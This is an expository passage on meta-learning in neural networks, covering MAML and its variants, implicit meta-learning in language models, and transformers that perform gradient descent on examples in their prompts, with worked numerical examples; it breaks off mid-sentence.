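The case that later layers learn from earlier layers' predictions is strongest for networks like Grubb and Bagnell's, whose layers are trained in sequence on held-out predictions. This is stacking with more levels, an extension that Wolpert proposed. The case is much weaker for ordinary deep networks. Their layers are not separate learners that make their own predictions, all the layers are trained on one shared error, and the later layers are not trained on held-out data that would reveal how reliable the earlier ones are. Dropping the held-out requirement, as Arsov and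 colleagues do, removes only one of these differences. If first-level models also no longer have to make predictions, every network with a hidden layer counts as a meta-learner, and the term means no more than "multilayer network".

After training, the correction is a fixed rule. Like the thermostat from the background section, the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small reduces a kind of error but keeps no record, so it treats the thousandth overconfident copy the same way as the first. Some researchers go further and claim that successive layers carry out successive steps of gradient descent on examples in the prompt. If so, the layers would be learning as the network runs. But refinement from layer to layer is not enough to show this, since a fixed rule can also refine an answer in steps.

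These corrections are also not learning to learn in the newer sense of the term, which requires an outer loop that improves a learning procedure. A correction that training has fixed in the weights is an ordinary product of learning, like an edge detector in an image network. "Learned correction" is the more accurate name for what researchers have found in trained networks, and it doesn't imply that the network will correct kinds of errors that never came up in training.

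## How some layers shape what other layers learn

Reading 2 concerns training, whereas a learned correction acts while the network runs. The weak form of Reading 2 requires only that some weights affect how others learn. The strong form also requires that some process selected the first weights for that effect.

### The smallest deep network

Two weights and no nonlinearity are enough to produce the effect:

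$$f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot x$$

Suppose training changes b and leaves a fixed. There is one example, with input 1 and target 2, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(ab − 2)². The slope of the loss for b is a(ab − 2), which already contains a. The output then multiplies the change in b by a once more, so with a step size of 0.1 the product moves in proportion to a²:

$$ab \leftarrow ab - 0.1\,a^2\,(ab - 2)$$

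If b starts at 0, the output is 0 and the loss is 2 for every value of a. After one step the results are very different:

| Frozen weight a | Output after one step | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

With a = 5, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, so the first step overshoots the target and further steps increase the error. With a = 0, b never learns. The four networks began as the same function and trained on the same example with the same rule for b, so only a can explain the difference.

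In a network this small, changing a has the same effect as changing the step size. Setting a = 3 gives the same result as training a single weight with a step size of 0.9. In larger networks, the upper layer can also make the network learn some outputs faster than others. If it multiplies one output by 3 and another by 0.5, the network learns the first output 36 times as fast as the second. An upper layer that mixes the outputs also changes the direction of the steps. Transforming a gradient in this way is called preconditioning.

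Ordinary training changes a as well. Ignoring a term that is tiny for small steps, each step then changes the product in proportion to a² + b², which is 0.5 when both weights are 0.5 and 8 when both are 2. So the steps get larger as the weights grow. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, derived the general rule for networks made only of linear layers. With small steps and starting weights near zero, gradient descent on a stack of matrices works like gradient descent on one matrix with a preconditioned gradient, which favours directions that training has already taken.

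Extra linear layers don't let a network represent anything new, so any gain in speed must come from how it learns. Arora and colleagues call this speedup implicit acceleration. In some of their experiments, it beat AdaGrad and AdaDelta, two methods for speeding up gradient descent. In linear regression, however, it appeared only when the loss raised errors to a power above two. Earlier work had found that extra depth slowed training slightly with squared error. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) presents adding linear layers as a practical way to speed up nonlinear networks too.

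Implicit acceleration supports the weak form of Reading 2 for ordinary training, but not the strong form. The upper weights grow because growing reduces the current error, and the training procedure does not compare upper layers by how well the lower layers learn.

### Selecting weights for how well others learn

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, does make that comparison. As in the earlier example of unfamiliar alphabets, its outer loop adjusts the starting weights θ, here so that one or a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. With a single step, it solves

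$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(D'_i,\; \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L(D_i, \theta)\big)$$

where D_i holds a few examples of task i, D′_i holds further examples of the same task, and α is the step size of the inner loop. The outer loop measures the loss after the step but adjusts the weights before it. Good starting weights therefore don't have to solve any task themselves, as long as one step from them goes a long way.

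In *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot*, Arnold, Iqbal and Sha (2021) applied MAML to the a·b·x network. Each task was to learn a line through the origin whose slope s was drawn at random around zero. They compared the two-weight network with a single weight c, which can represent the same lines. The best starting point for c is 0, since positive and negative slopes are equally likely. One step of size α then moves c to αs, so a step size of 0.1 takes it a tenth of the way to s.

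MAML brings the two-weight network to a = 1/√α and b = 0, or to an equivalent point. One step from there changes b to √α·s and leaves a unchanged, so the product is exactly s. With a step size of α = 0.1, a is about 3.16, slightly above the best value in the table. MAML reaches this value of a because b learns well under it, so even a two-weight network can satisfy the strong form of Reading 2.

This comparison overstates the benefit of depth. A single weight with a step size of 1 would also reach s in one step from any starting point, so the second weight only acts as a learned step size. Step size is less likely to explain the results of Arnold and colleagues' experiments with images, because they tuned it separately for each model.

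The image task was to sort pictures into five unfamiliar classes after five examples of each. After MAML training, logistic regression, which has only one layer, did little better than the 20% expected from guessing, both on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and on CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs. Adding linear layers improved accuracy a lot, even though they did not let the model represent any new functions. A further test multiplied the trained linear layers into a single matrix before the model adapted to a new task. The merged model computed the same function as the layered one but adapted poorly. This is the best evidence in the paper for Reading 2, because it shows that two models can give identical answers and still learn very differently.

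Arnold and colleagues also built a separate network, Meta-KFO, that alters a model's gradients without adding anything to the model itself. For a network with two convolutional layers (the standard kind for images), it raised accuracy from 66.6% to 96.6% on Omniglot, from 62.2% to 69.6% on CIFAR-FS, and from 52.6% to 59.1% on mini-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. The gain shrank as they added convolutional layers. They conclude that the upper layers of a deep network transform the gradients of the lower layers much as an external optimizer would, so a deep enough network gains little from a real one. The shrinking gain fits that account, but deeper networks were also more accurate without Meta-KFO and so had less room to improve.

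### How much a starting point can control

In the a·b·x network, a can only make b learn faster, slower or not at all. Finn and Levine (2017) studied how far this kind of control extends in deep networks in *Meta-Learning and Universality*. They proved that a sufficiently deep network, given the right starting weights, can approximate any learning algorithm with a single gradient step. They define a learning algorithm as any function that takes a training set and a new input and returns an answer.

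The proof relies on depth because one gradient step can change a single layer only in limited ways. The step changes the layer's weight matrix by the product of two lists, the error at the layer's output and the activations at its input, and most possible changes to the matrix don't have that form. In a stack of N linear layers, the step changes all N matrices, so their product can change in up to N independent ways. Finn and Levine choose the weights so that information about the training input, its label and the new input travels through separate channels. The final layers can then combine the three in whatever way the target algorithm requires.

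When there are several training examples, the theorem covers only algorithms that ignore their order. It holds for squared error and the usual classification loss, but not for every loss. It shows only that suitable weights exist, and doesn't show that MAML will find them or that a network of practical size can hold them. Still, it removes one natural objection to Reading 2, that a fixed rule such as gradient descent must limit how other layers can shape learning. That freedom to shape learning also allows starting points from which later fine-tuning fails.

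### The feature-reuse objection

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, found that the lower layers of a MAML network hardly change when it learns a new task. Those layers should change considerably if the upper layers steer their learning. The researchers trained a network on mini-ImageNet with MAML, then froze all four convolutional layers while it learned new tasks, so that only the final layer could change. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 61.0% with five examples per class, and from 46.9% to 46.3% with one. They also compared each layer's activations before and after normal adaptation, when no layers were frozen. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was above 0.9 for each convolutional layer and below 0.5 for the final layer. The final layer has to change because the same output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next.

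They then removed the lower layers from the inner loop during training as well, and called this method ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". ANIL scored 61.5% on the same mini-ImageNet task. On Omniglot, with 20 classes and one example of each, it scored 96.2%, compared with 93.7% for MAML.

Feature reuse is compatible with Reading 2, even in its strong form, because the outer loop selects the lower layers so that the final layer learns quickly on top of them. But the influence runs upwards through good features, not downwards through transformed gradients. Arnold and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. Their two-layer network scored 91.0% on Omniglot with ANIL, against 66.6% with MAML. Leaving the lower layers unchanged during adaptation therefore recovers most of the gain that Meta-KFO achieved by transforming their gradients, and a little over half of it on CIFAR-FS and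 mini-ImageNet.

*BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) did the reverse of ANIL and let only the lower layers adapt. The outer loop still trained the final layer, but the inner loop held it fixed, as a is in a·b·x. With five examples per class, BOIL scored 66.5% on mini-ImageNet, against 61.8% for MAML and 63.0% for ANIL. The gap was much larger on a dataset of car models, where BOIL scored 75.2%, MAML 53.2% and ANIL 62.0%. BOIL also did better when the new tasks were unlike the old ones. After training on cars, it classified mini-ImageNet pictures from one example per class with 33.7% accuracy, compared with 27.0% for MAML and 28.7% for ANIL. Guessing gives 20%. The authors admit that their settings suited BOIL better than the other methods, but they report that it also scores higher when each method has its own best settings.

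Oh and colleagues suggest that the frozen final layer works partly as a preconditioner for the layers below it. Letting it learn, even at a tenth of the speed of the other layers, cut accuracy on mini-ImageNet from 66.5% to 38.8%. So lower layers can do the learning when the layer above them is selected for that purpose, but MAML tends to find solutions in which they don't. *Meta-ticket* (2022) concludes that feature reuse may be a poor strategy for tasks that differ from those in training.

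An outer loop can also select the teaching signal. *Learning to Learn with Feedback and Local Plasticity* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2020) replaces backpropagation in the inner loop with extra feedback connections that carry the right answer or the error from the output straight to each learning layer. The signal shifts the layer's activations, and a local rule then strengthens weights between units that are active together. The outer loop sets the feedback connections, the starting weights and each weight's learning rate.

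They compared this with a control in which only the output layer learns, which is pure feature reuse. One task was to learn ten sine waves from a stream of examples, each presented once. The error was 0.050 for the control, 0.00051 with three learning layers and selected feedback, and 0.00057 with three layers and gradient descent. When the waves came one after another instead of mixed together, the error was 0.035 for the control, 0.0068 with selected feedback and 0.069 with gradient descent, so the feedback network forgot much less. On mini-ImageNet, the error rate was 48.2% for the control and 42.5% with two learning layers, the same as with gradient descent.

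These results show that feature reuse does not explain all meta-learning, even if it largely explains MAML's performance on the standard image tasks. They also directly satisfy the strong form of Reading 2, since the feedback connections serve only to change how other weights learn. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar prove their own universality theorem for examples that arrive one at a time, but they caution that such theorems have little bearing on practical usefulness.

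### Whether ordinary training does this

MAML, BOIL and the feedback networks all have an outer loop that someone designed, but language models mostly train without one. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B in two stages to test whether an ordinary training run can leave a network in a state that changes what it learns next.

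The data concerned 4,000 famous people, most of them under random aliases. Each definition linked an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag made of random letters. Separate documents contained questions and answers that used only the alias, such as a question about what xyz did, with the answer "queen". In the first stage, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers and definitions with another tag never did, so the tag indicated whether a definition came from a reliable source.

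In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, without questions. All of these definitions were correct, whichever tag they carried. Even so, the model later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. This held on average over 20 runs, each with fresh tags and aliases. The training loss was almost the same for both groups of definitions, so the model hadn't simply fitted one group better.

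The model answered without the definitions in its prompt, so this was not in-context learning. *Meta- (out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (2023), a workshop version of the work, therefore called it meta-out-of-context learning. The later name, implicit meta-learning, reflects the lack of an explicit outer loop. For the same reason, this learning does not meet the stricter definition of meta-learning that Hospedales and colleagues prefer.

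The effect is small, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced it in several families of language models, in an image network, and, weakly, in a small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at a billion weights and grew with size. It depended on the wording of the definition, and was consistent only when the name came last. It also grew as the tag more accurately predicted whether a definition was true. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag.

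Some second-stage definitions carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag, which doesn't fit the idea that it had learned to trust the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation for this. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, while making it somewhat worse at learning from definitions with either familiar tag. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

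### Two explanations for implicit meta-learning

One proposed explanation is gradient alignment. A training step on a definition changes the loss on a related question by approximately

$$\Delta L_{question} \approx -\eta \; g_{definition} \cdot g_{question}$$

where η is the step size and each g is the gradient for that text. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition perfectly and gain nothing on the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these angles for the second-stage aliases before the model had trained on any of them. The gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag.

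This measurement nearly restates the effect, because better alignment amounts to faster transfer from definitions to answers over one small step. It is harder to explain why ordinary training would align the gradients more for one tag than for the other. Earlier theory indicates that training on small random batches of data favours weights at which the gradients of different batches agree, and other work had identified such agreement as the key ingredient of MAML. If that applies here, small batches partly serve as an outer loop, though no one intended it, and the strong form of Reading 2 would hold for ordinary training. Consistent with this, the effect weakened as batches grew and practically vanished when each step used the whole dataset. But overall accuracy fell in those runs too, so the evidence is inconclusive.

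The other explanation, selective retrieval, is that the model stores definitions with the two tags in slightly different places among its weights and learns to draw mainly on the reliable store when it answers. New definitions would go to the same places as old ones with the same tag. To check this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's activations during a question, which tag the alias's definition had carried. The classifier failed for the standard wording. They conclude that the model probably doesn't infer the tag while answering, though it might still retrieve only from the reliable store and get noise for every other alias.

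The two explanations are compatible, but selective retrieval offers less support for Reading 2. If selective retrieval is the whole explanation, the model may have stored both groups of new definitions equally well, and the first stage changed only which of them it could use. Under the gradient alignment explanation, the first stage changed how well each update carried over to the answers.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a third interpretation, that the model infers a source is reliable because this would explain its training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered a similar idea, that the tags come to mean "is" and "isn't", but they doubted that anyone could have predicted their results from it. When they used those words as tags and skipped the first stage, "is" definitions produced better answers about names but not about attributes such as nationality.

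*Taken out of context* (2023), by Berglund and colleagues, varied the setup by using two sources that make conflicting claims about how certain chatbots behave. For some chatbots, the training data also included demonstrations that matched the reliable source. The experiment tested which source the model followed for the other chatbots. *Out-of-Context Abduction* cites this work and that of Krasheninnikov and colleagues as showing that models absorb more from reliable sources.

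*Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, reports a related effect in models trained from scratch. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the model stored far less of the useful knowledge. Putting a special token in front of every useful document recovered much of the loss. With the token, a model that saw each fact 300 times stored about as much as one that saw it 100 times with no junk. Documents counted as useful if their facts recurred often, whether or not those facts agreed with other documents.

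Tests on real web text are less direct. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that putting each document's web address in front of it made training more efficient. Random strings worked as well as real addresses, as long as each address always got the same string. The paper suggests, as a preliminary hypothesis, that the model learns to prioritize useful sources. But the strings also group documents by source and topic, which might help even if no source has more influence than another. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models discount untrustworthy material in their input, calls the models trained with such labels "small proofs of concept". A more direct test would follow the two-stage design by training a model on labelled web text, then giving it new facts under familiar addresses and measuring whether it retains more from the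 sources that had proved useful.

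## How a network with fixed weights can run a learning algorithm

Reading 3 concerns networks whose weights no longer change, unlike those in MAML and implicit meta-learning. If such a network gets better at a task as examples arrive, the improvement must come from its activations, and the question is what procedure the layers carry out on them.

### Recurrent networks that learn in their activations

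A recurrent network takes in a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, trained such a network to learn functions. At each step it received a new input and the right answer to the previous one, and had to produce the right answer to the new input. Every sequence used a different function, so training could reduce the error only by making the network better at working out a function from the examples so far.

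In the hardest test, an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to keep stored activations from being overwritten too quickly, had to approximate quadratics in two variables with six random coefficients. After the outer loop trained it on 128 of these functions, with up to 1,000 examples of each, it could approximate a new one from about 35 examples. On an easier task with Boolean functions, an older recurrent design failed, and so did a fully recurrent network trained in two different ways, so the outer loop may not find a learning algorithm even if a recurrent network can hold one in principle.

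*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to reinforcement learning, where a network receives rewards for its actions instead of right answers. One task was a slot machine with two arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. An LSTM with 48 units chose an arm 100 times per machine, and its input at each step included its last choice and the resulting reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the weights on 20,000 machines. With the weights frozen, the network lost less reward on new machines than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard methods for this problem, but more than Gittins indices, which have an optimality guarantee. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they show what the setup can achieve rather than its usual performance. Without the reward in its input, the network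 performed at chance.

The procedure inside the network can be very different from the one that trained it. In another task, nine arms paid 1, one paid 5, and an eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which arm paid 5. With five pulls per machine, the best plan is to pull the eleventh arm first, giving up some immediate reward, and then collect 5 four times. The trained network did this. When the chances of a payout drifted over time, the network gave recent rewards more weight if the drift was fast, in effect adjusting its own learning rate. But what networks learned was specialised to their training tasks. Those trained on machines where two arms' chances of paying out always added up to one did well on such machines, but worse when the arms were independent.

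Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used nearly the same setup but compared the result with more methods. With five arms and 100 pulls, their network earned an average of 78.7, against 78.3 for Gittins indices. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9 against 463.7. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate recorded choices of the Gittins method, it performed as well as that method. So suitable weights existed for the harder problem too, but reinforcement learning had not found them.

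### Whether a second algorithm is a surprise

Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind and one of Wang's co-authors, later made these results sound more mysterious in an interview. He said his group had not set out to design a meta-learning algorithm, but when they trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks, a second learning algorithm emerged by itself. This seemed to require only a system with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar tasks. Some people concerned with AI safety took this as evidence that learning algorithms nobody designed will readily appear inside trained networks.

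The objection was that this is elementary reinforcement learning theory. Suppose one arm of a slot machine pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which arm is better varies from machine to machine. A policy that ignores its past rewards earns 0.5 per pull on average. A policy that tries one arm, then stays with it permanently if it wins or switches permanently if it loses, averages 0.82 on each later pull. Training for reward therefore favours policies that depend on past rewards, which on this task means policies that learn. Duan and colleagues make the same argument about their own objective, which they say forces the agent to adapt continually.

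*Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) describes its trained network both as a freestanding reinforcement learning algorithm and as an ordinary solution to a task with hidden information, namely which task is currently active. Both descriptions can be true of the same network. The critics seem to be right that some kind of learning was to be expected. Wang and colleagues' paper also presents the setup as a deliberate extension of Hochreiter's, which is hard to reconcile with "spontaneous" in any strong sense. But the theory predicts only that good behaviour must depend on the past, not which procedure a network will acquire or how well that procedure will work on machines unlike those in training.

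The behaviour also doesn't reveal much about the procedure. The policy that earns 0.82 needs to remember only which arm to pull, and it doesn't search over possible plans. Improvement with experience isn't enough for the safety argument about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves carry out optimization. To find out what a network is computing, researchers need a specific algorithm to compare it with.

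### One layer of attention as one gradient step

For transformers, the best-known candidate is gradient descent on a linear model. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives a construction in which a single layer of simplified attention performs one step of it.

Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The model to fit is y = wx, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the examples. If r_i = y_i − wx_i is the error that remains on example i, a gradient step with step size η changes the slope to

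$$w' = w + \eta \sum_i r_i x_i$$

Multiplying by the query gives the new prediction for the query, and multiplying by x_j gives the new error on example j:

$$p' = p + \eta \sum_i r_i\,(x_i x_q), \qquad r_j' = r_j - \eta \sum_i r_i\,(x_i x_j)$$

Neither formula contains w, so a network can carry out the step by updating its prediction and the remaining errors, without storing a slope.

Attention computes a sum of the same form. Linear attention leaves out the step that turns scores into shares, called softmax, and uses the products of queries and keys directly, so its output at position j is

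$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_j)$$

If the key is the input x_i, the query is the input x_j, and the value is −η times the error r_i, this attention output is exactly the change to r_j. Fixed weights can produce these keys, queries and values because they only have to select the right entry at each position and multiply it by a constant. At the start w is 0, so the error on each example is its answer, which is already in the prompt.

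The query's position starts with a 0 where the examples have their answers. The same update applied there produces the prediction with a minus sign, which the final readout reverses. With a step size of 0.1, the first layer adds 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3 to the prediction. It also reduces the errors on the two examples from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, and the next layer works on those:

| Layer | Errors it receives | Change in prediction | Implied slope | Prediction for 3 |
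|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The right answer is 6, and each layer halves the remaining error.

Layer 2 therefore learns from layer 1's output. It receives the errors that remain on the examples after layer 1, and it would make a larger correction if layer 1 had done worse. The copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small also responds to an earlier prediction, but it has no right answers to compare that prediction with, whereas the prompt supplies them to these layers. The process has all four marks of learning, and the errors are both the state that changes and the signal that directs the change.

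The construction differs from a real transformer in several ways. It leaves out the softmax, puts each input and its answer at the same position, and lets only the examples supply keys and values. It also lets earlier examples attend to later ones, which language models don't allow. Without that access, (1, 2) could no longer use (2, 4) to update its error. The first three predictions would be 3, 4.74 and 5.73. Later predictions would overshoot, and after eight layers the prediction would still be about 6.73, while unrestricted gradient descent would have reached 5.98. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues note this bias in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) and give a different construction for deep models that avoids it.

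### Whether training finds these weights

Like Finn and Levine's theorem, this construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so the next step is to train a network without specifying the algorithm.

In the 2022 experiments, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks. Each task used a new random linear rule and included ten examples, each with ten input numbers between −1 and 1. On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of the constructed layer with its best step size, and the implied slopes matched too.

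Two different algorithms could still give similar answers, so the researchers also compared the weights. They corrected for differences of scale that don't affect the output, then averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones. The averaged layer had the same loss as the two originals. Averaging the weights of two unrelated algorithms would probably have produced a layer that ran neither well.

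The trained layer also failed where gradient descent fails. The step size is fixed in the weights, so it suits only inputs of about the size seen in training. If the inputs and answers in the worked example were twice as large, the first step would take the slope to 4 instead of 1, and the error would be as large as before but in the opposite direction. When the researchers made the inputs larger than in training, the losses of the trained layer and of gradient descent rose together. I would expect a layer that had learned a more general method to do better on these inputs, so the shared failures are some of the most convincing evidence that the layer is doing gradient descent.

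Networks with two or five layers of linear attention had lower losses than the same number of ordinary gradient descent steps, and they closely matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++. At each layer, GD++ takes a gradient step and also shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which is a form of preconditioning. Suppose the squared inputs sum to 10 for one feature and to 1 for another. A step size small enough to be safe for the first feature makes learning slow for the second. Multiplying the features by 0.5 and 0.95 brings the sums to 2.5 and about 0.9, so one step size suits both much better.

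The evidence for the five-layer network is weaker than for the single layer. The construction matched it only with a separate step size and shrinkage setting for each layer, and averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss, unlike in the single-layer case. Networks with softmax also resembled the construction, though less closely.

Another experiment put inputs and answers at separate positions, as in ordinary text. A two-layer network then matched only one step of gradient descent and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before its performance jumped, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the neighbouring position. The first layer seems to copy each answer next to its input, and only the second layer does the fitting. The researchers couldn't get this to work with linear attention in the first layer, because the copying needed softmax.

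### What the trained layers do

All the 2022 networks trained on explicit regression tasks, so their training directly rewarded learning from examples. The 2023 study trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. Each sequence followed its own random rule. In the simplest case, the rule was s_{t+1} = Ws_t plus noise, where s_t is a list of numbers and W is a random matrix specific to that sequence. As with the slot machines, the transformers still had to learn from what came earlier, because no single W stored in their weights could predict all the sequences.

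A single layer of linear attention again learned to perform one step of gradient descent, with both the starting point and the step size learned. Von Oswald and colleagues compare this to MAML running inside the network. In a six-layer version, they could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 numbers and lose almost no accuracy.

They then probed standard transformers with seven attention layers, softmax and MLPs. A probe is a simple readout trained to recover a chosen quantity from a network's activations. At step 50 of a sequence, a probe on the first attention layer's output could recover item 49 almost perfectly, but not earlier items. The theory requires this because each training example for the inner model is a pair of neighbouring items. When each item showed only part of the system's state, so that a good prediction needed several past items, the probe could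 recover items back to 46.

Probes of the later layers recovered the next item more accurately with each layer and with longer sequences. They also recovered inputs rescaled as the deep construction predicts. So the early layers seem to assemble a set of examples, and the later ones fit a model to it. For sequences with nonlinear rules, the early MLPs also computed features in which the rule became linear.

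Probes show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. One experiment partly tested use by replacing one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When each item was a long enough list, replacing any layer after the first changed the loss little, but the first layer could not be replaced this way. This is consistent with the first layer copying and the later layers doing linear fitting.

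After training on sequences, the networks were given regression examples laid out as input, answer, input, answer. Their predictions briefly got worse at first, then improved with more examples. The theory also explains this early decline. A first layer that joins every pair of neighbours would turn the prompt 1, 2, 2, 4 into the intended examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) plus a false one, (2, 2), made from the first answer and the second input. Ordinary least squares also got worse at first when given the same false pairs.

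The study's other argument is less persuasive. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a new attention layer, the mesa-layer, which solves the whole least-squares problem at once. A network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer outperformed the seven-layer transformers. This shows that least squares suits these tasks, but standard transformers could be using a different method that performs less well.

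A more direct test would be to change an error inside the network and check whether the prediction changes as expected. In the worked example, the error on (1, 2) is 1 after the first layer. If a researcher changed it to 2, the second layer should predict 4.8 instead of 4.5. Passing this test at many layers and positions would show that the network uses the errors rather than just carrying them along.

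### Backpropagation in the forward pass

In *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2021) asked whether a network could use only its forward computation to run backpropagation, a more complex algorithm than gradient descent on a linear model.

Variable shared meta-learning (VSML) replaces every weight of an ordinary network with a tiny LSTM. The LSTMs pass messages forwards, as activations normally travel, and backwards, as error signals do. They all share the same roughly 2,400 trained parameters, but each has its own state, and together these states contain about 257,000 changeable numbers. An ordinary recurrent network, by contrast, has far more weights than activations, so it has plenty of room to memorise the training tasks but little memory for learning new ones.

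To teach the system backpropagation, they ran an ordinary network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained the LSTMs to reproduce its outputs, error signals and weight changes. Each LSTM had to keep a simulated weight in its state and update it as backpropagation would. They then froze the shared parameters, and the system learned to classify digits with 90% accuracy without a hidden layer and 87% with one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures not used in the training, it reached 80% and 76%. Real gradient descent did better, perhaps because small errors in the imitation build up over many updates.

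This shows that fixed weights can run an approximate version of backpropagation, and that training can find such weights when backpropagation supplies the targets. It doesn't show that a network would arrive at backpropagation by itself. In another experiment, Kirsch and Schmidhuber gave VSML no algorithm to copy and selected its parameters only for how well it learned to recognize digits over 500 examples. The resulting algorithm initially learned faster than gradient descent and also worked on Fashion-MNIST, whereas an ordinary recurrent meta-learner overfitted badly.

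When the researchers showed the network each digit twice in a row, it nearly always got the second one right with high confidence, while gradient descent learned much more slowly or forgot earlier digits. They call this fast association. The outer loop had produced a learning method other than gradient descent, which is a good reason not to assume that every network that learns in its activations does so by gradient descent.

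### Other algorithms that fit the same results

Even on linear regression, several algorithms can explain much of what toy transformers do. One is retrieval, where the network finds the most similar example and returns its answer. For the query 3, the nearest example is (2, 4), so retrieval would give 4, and adding layers would not change that to the correct answer, 6. Retrieval also needs a strongly nonlinear softmax, but the later layers in the 2023 study were almost linear. In the same study, retrieval became less accurate as the items became longer lists, while the accuracy of least squares barely changed. Retrieval is therefore a poor explanation for these networks, though it might describe others.

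Newton's method is a more serious rival. It divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss, which in the worked example is 1² + 2² = 5. The gradient at slope 0 is −10, so a single step gives the correct slope of 2. With many features this division becomes a matrix inversion, which a network could approximate over several layers. A standard way to approximate the inverse m of a number s is to repeat m ← m(2 − sm). Starting from m = 0.1, the same number as the step size above, the two methods give these slopes:

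| Estimate | Gradient descent | Approximate Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

The first two estimates are identical, so the methods may be indistinguishable in very shallow networks. After that, Newton's method squares the relative error at every step, while gradient descent only halves it. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers converge at the faster rate, a possibility that *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) also studies. The 2023 paper cites an intermediate result by Ahn and colleagues, in which transformers learn gradient descent with preconditioning that adapts to the data.

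The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. GD++ departs from plain gradient descent, and in the 2023 construction, most layers approximate the same inverse that Newton's method uses, and a single gradient step follows. So "gradient descent" describes deep networks only loosely, and "iterative least squares" is probably closer.

Bayesian averaging is a different kind of alternative explanation, because it specifies what answer the network should give but not how to compute it. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible rule, updates these probabilities using the examples, and averages the rules' predictions, weighted by probability. If the slopes in training follow a bell curve around 0 with variance 1, and the answers have noise of variance 1, the averaged slope in the worked example is 10/(5 + 1), or about 1.67. The prediction is then 5, compared with 5.25 after three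 steps of gradient descent. A network could also reach the Bayesian answer by gradient descent on a loss that penalises large slopes, and von Oswald and colleagues say that the algorithm they found amounts to this kind of Bayesian inference.

The two accounts predict different answers when the training tasks cover only a few rules. Suppose every training task had a slope of 1 or 3, and the prompt now contains (1, 4) and (2, 8), which have a slope of 4. A Bayesian learner with that training would settle on 3, the closest slope in its training tasks, and answer 9 for the query 3, while least squares would answer 12. Only least squares would have learned a rule absent from training, so a test like this provides more evidence about Reading 3 than a close match on familiar tasks does.

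## Whether large language models learn this way from their prompts

The transformers in the previous section trained on artificial numbers, many of them only on regression tasks. Language models train on ordinary text, most of which isn't laid out as solved examples followed by a new question. They still do better when a prompt contains examples, but they might do so without fitting a model to errors.

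### The claim that prompting is hidden fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that giving a language model examples in its prompt amounts to fine-tuning it, which means training it further on those examples. Their argument starts from a single linear layer. When gradient descent trains this layer on inputs x_i, it adds a product of an error signal e_i and an input for each example, so the trained layer returns

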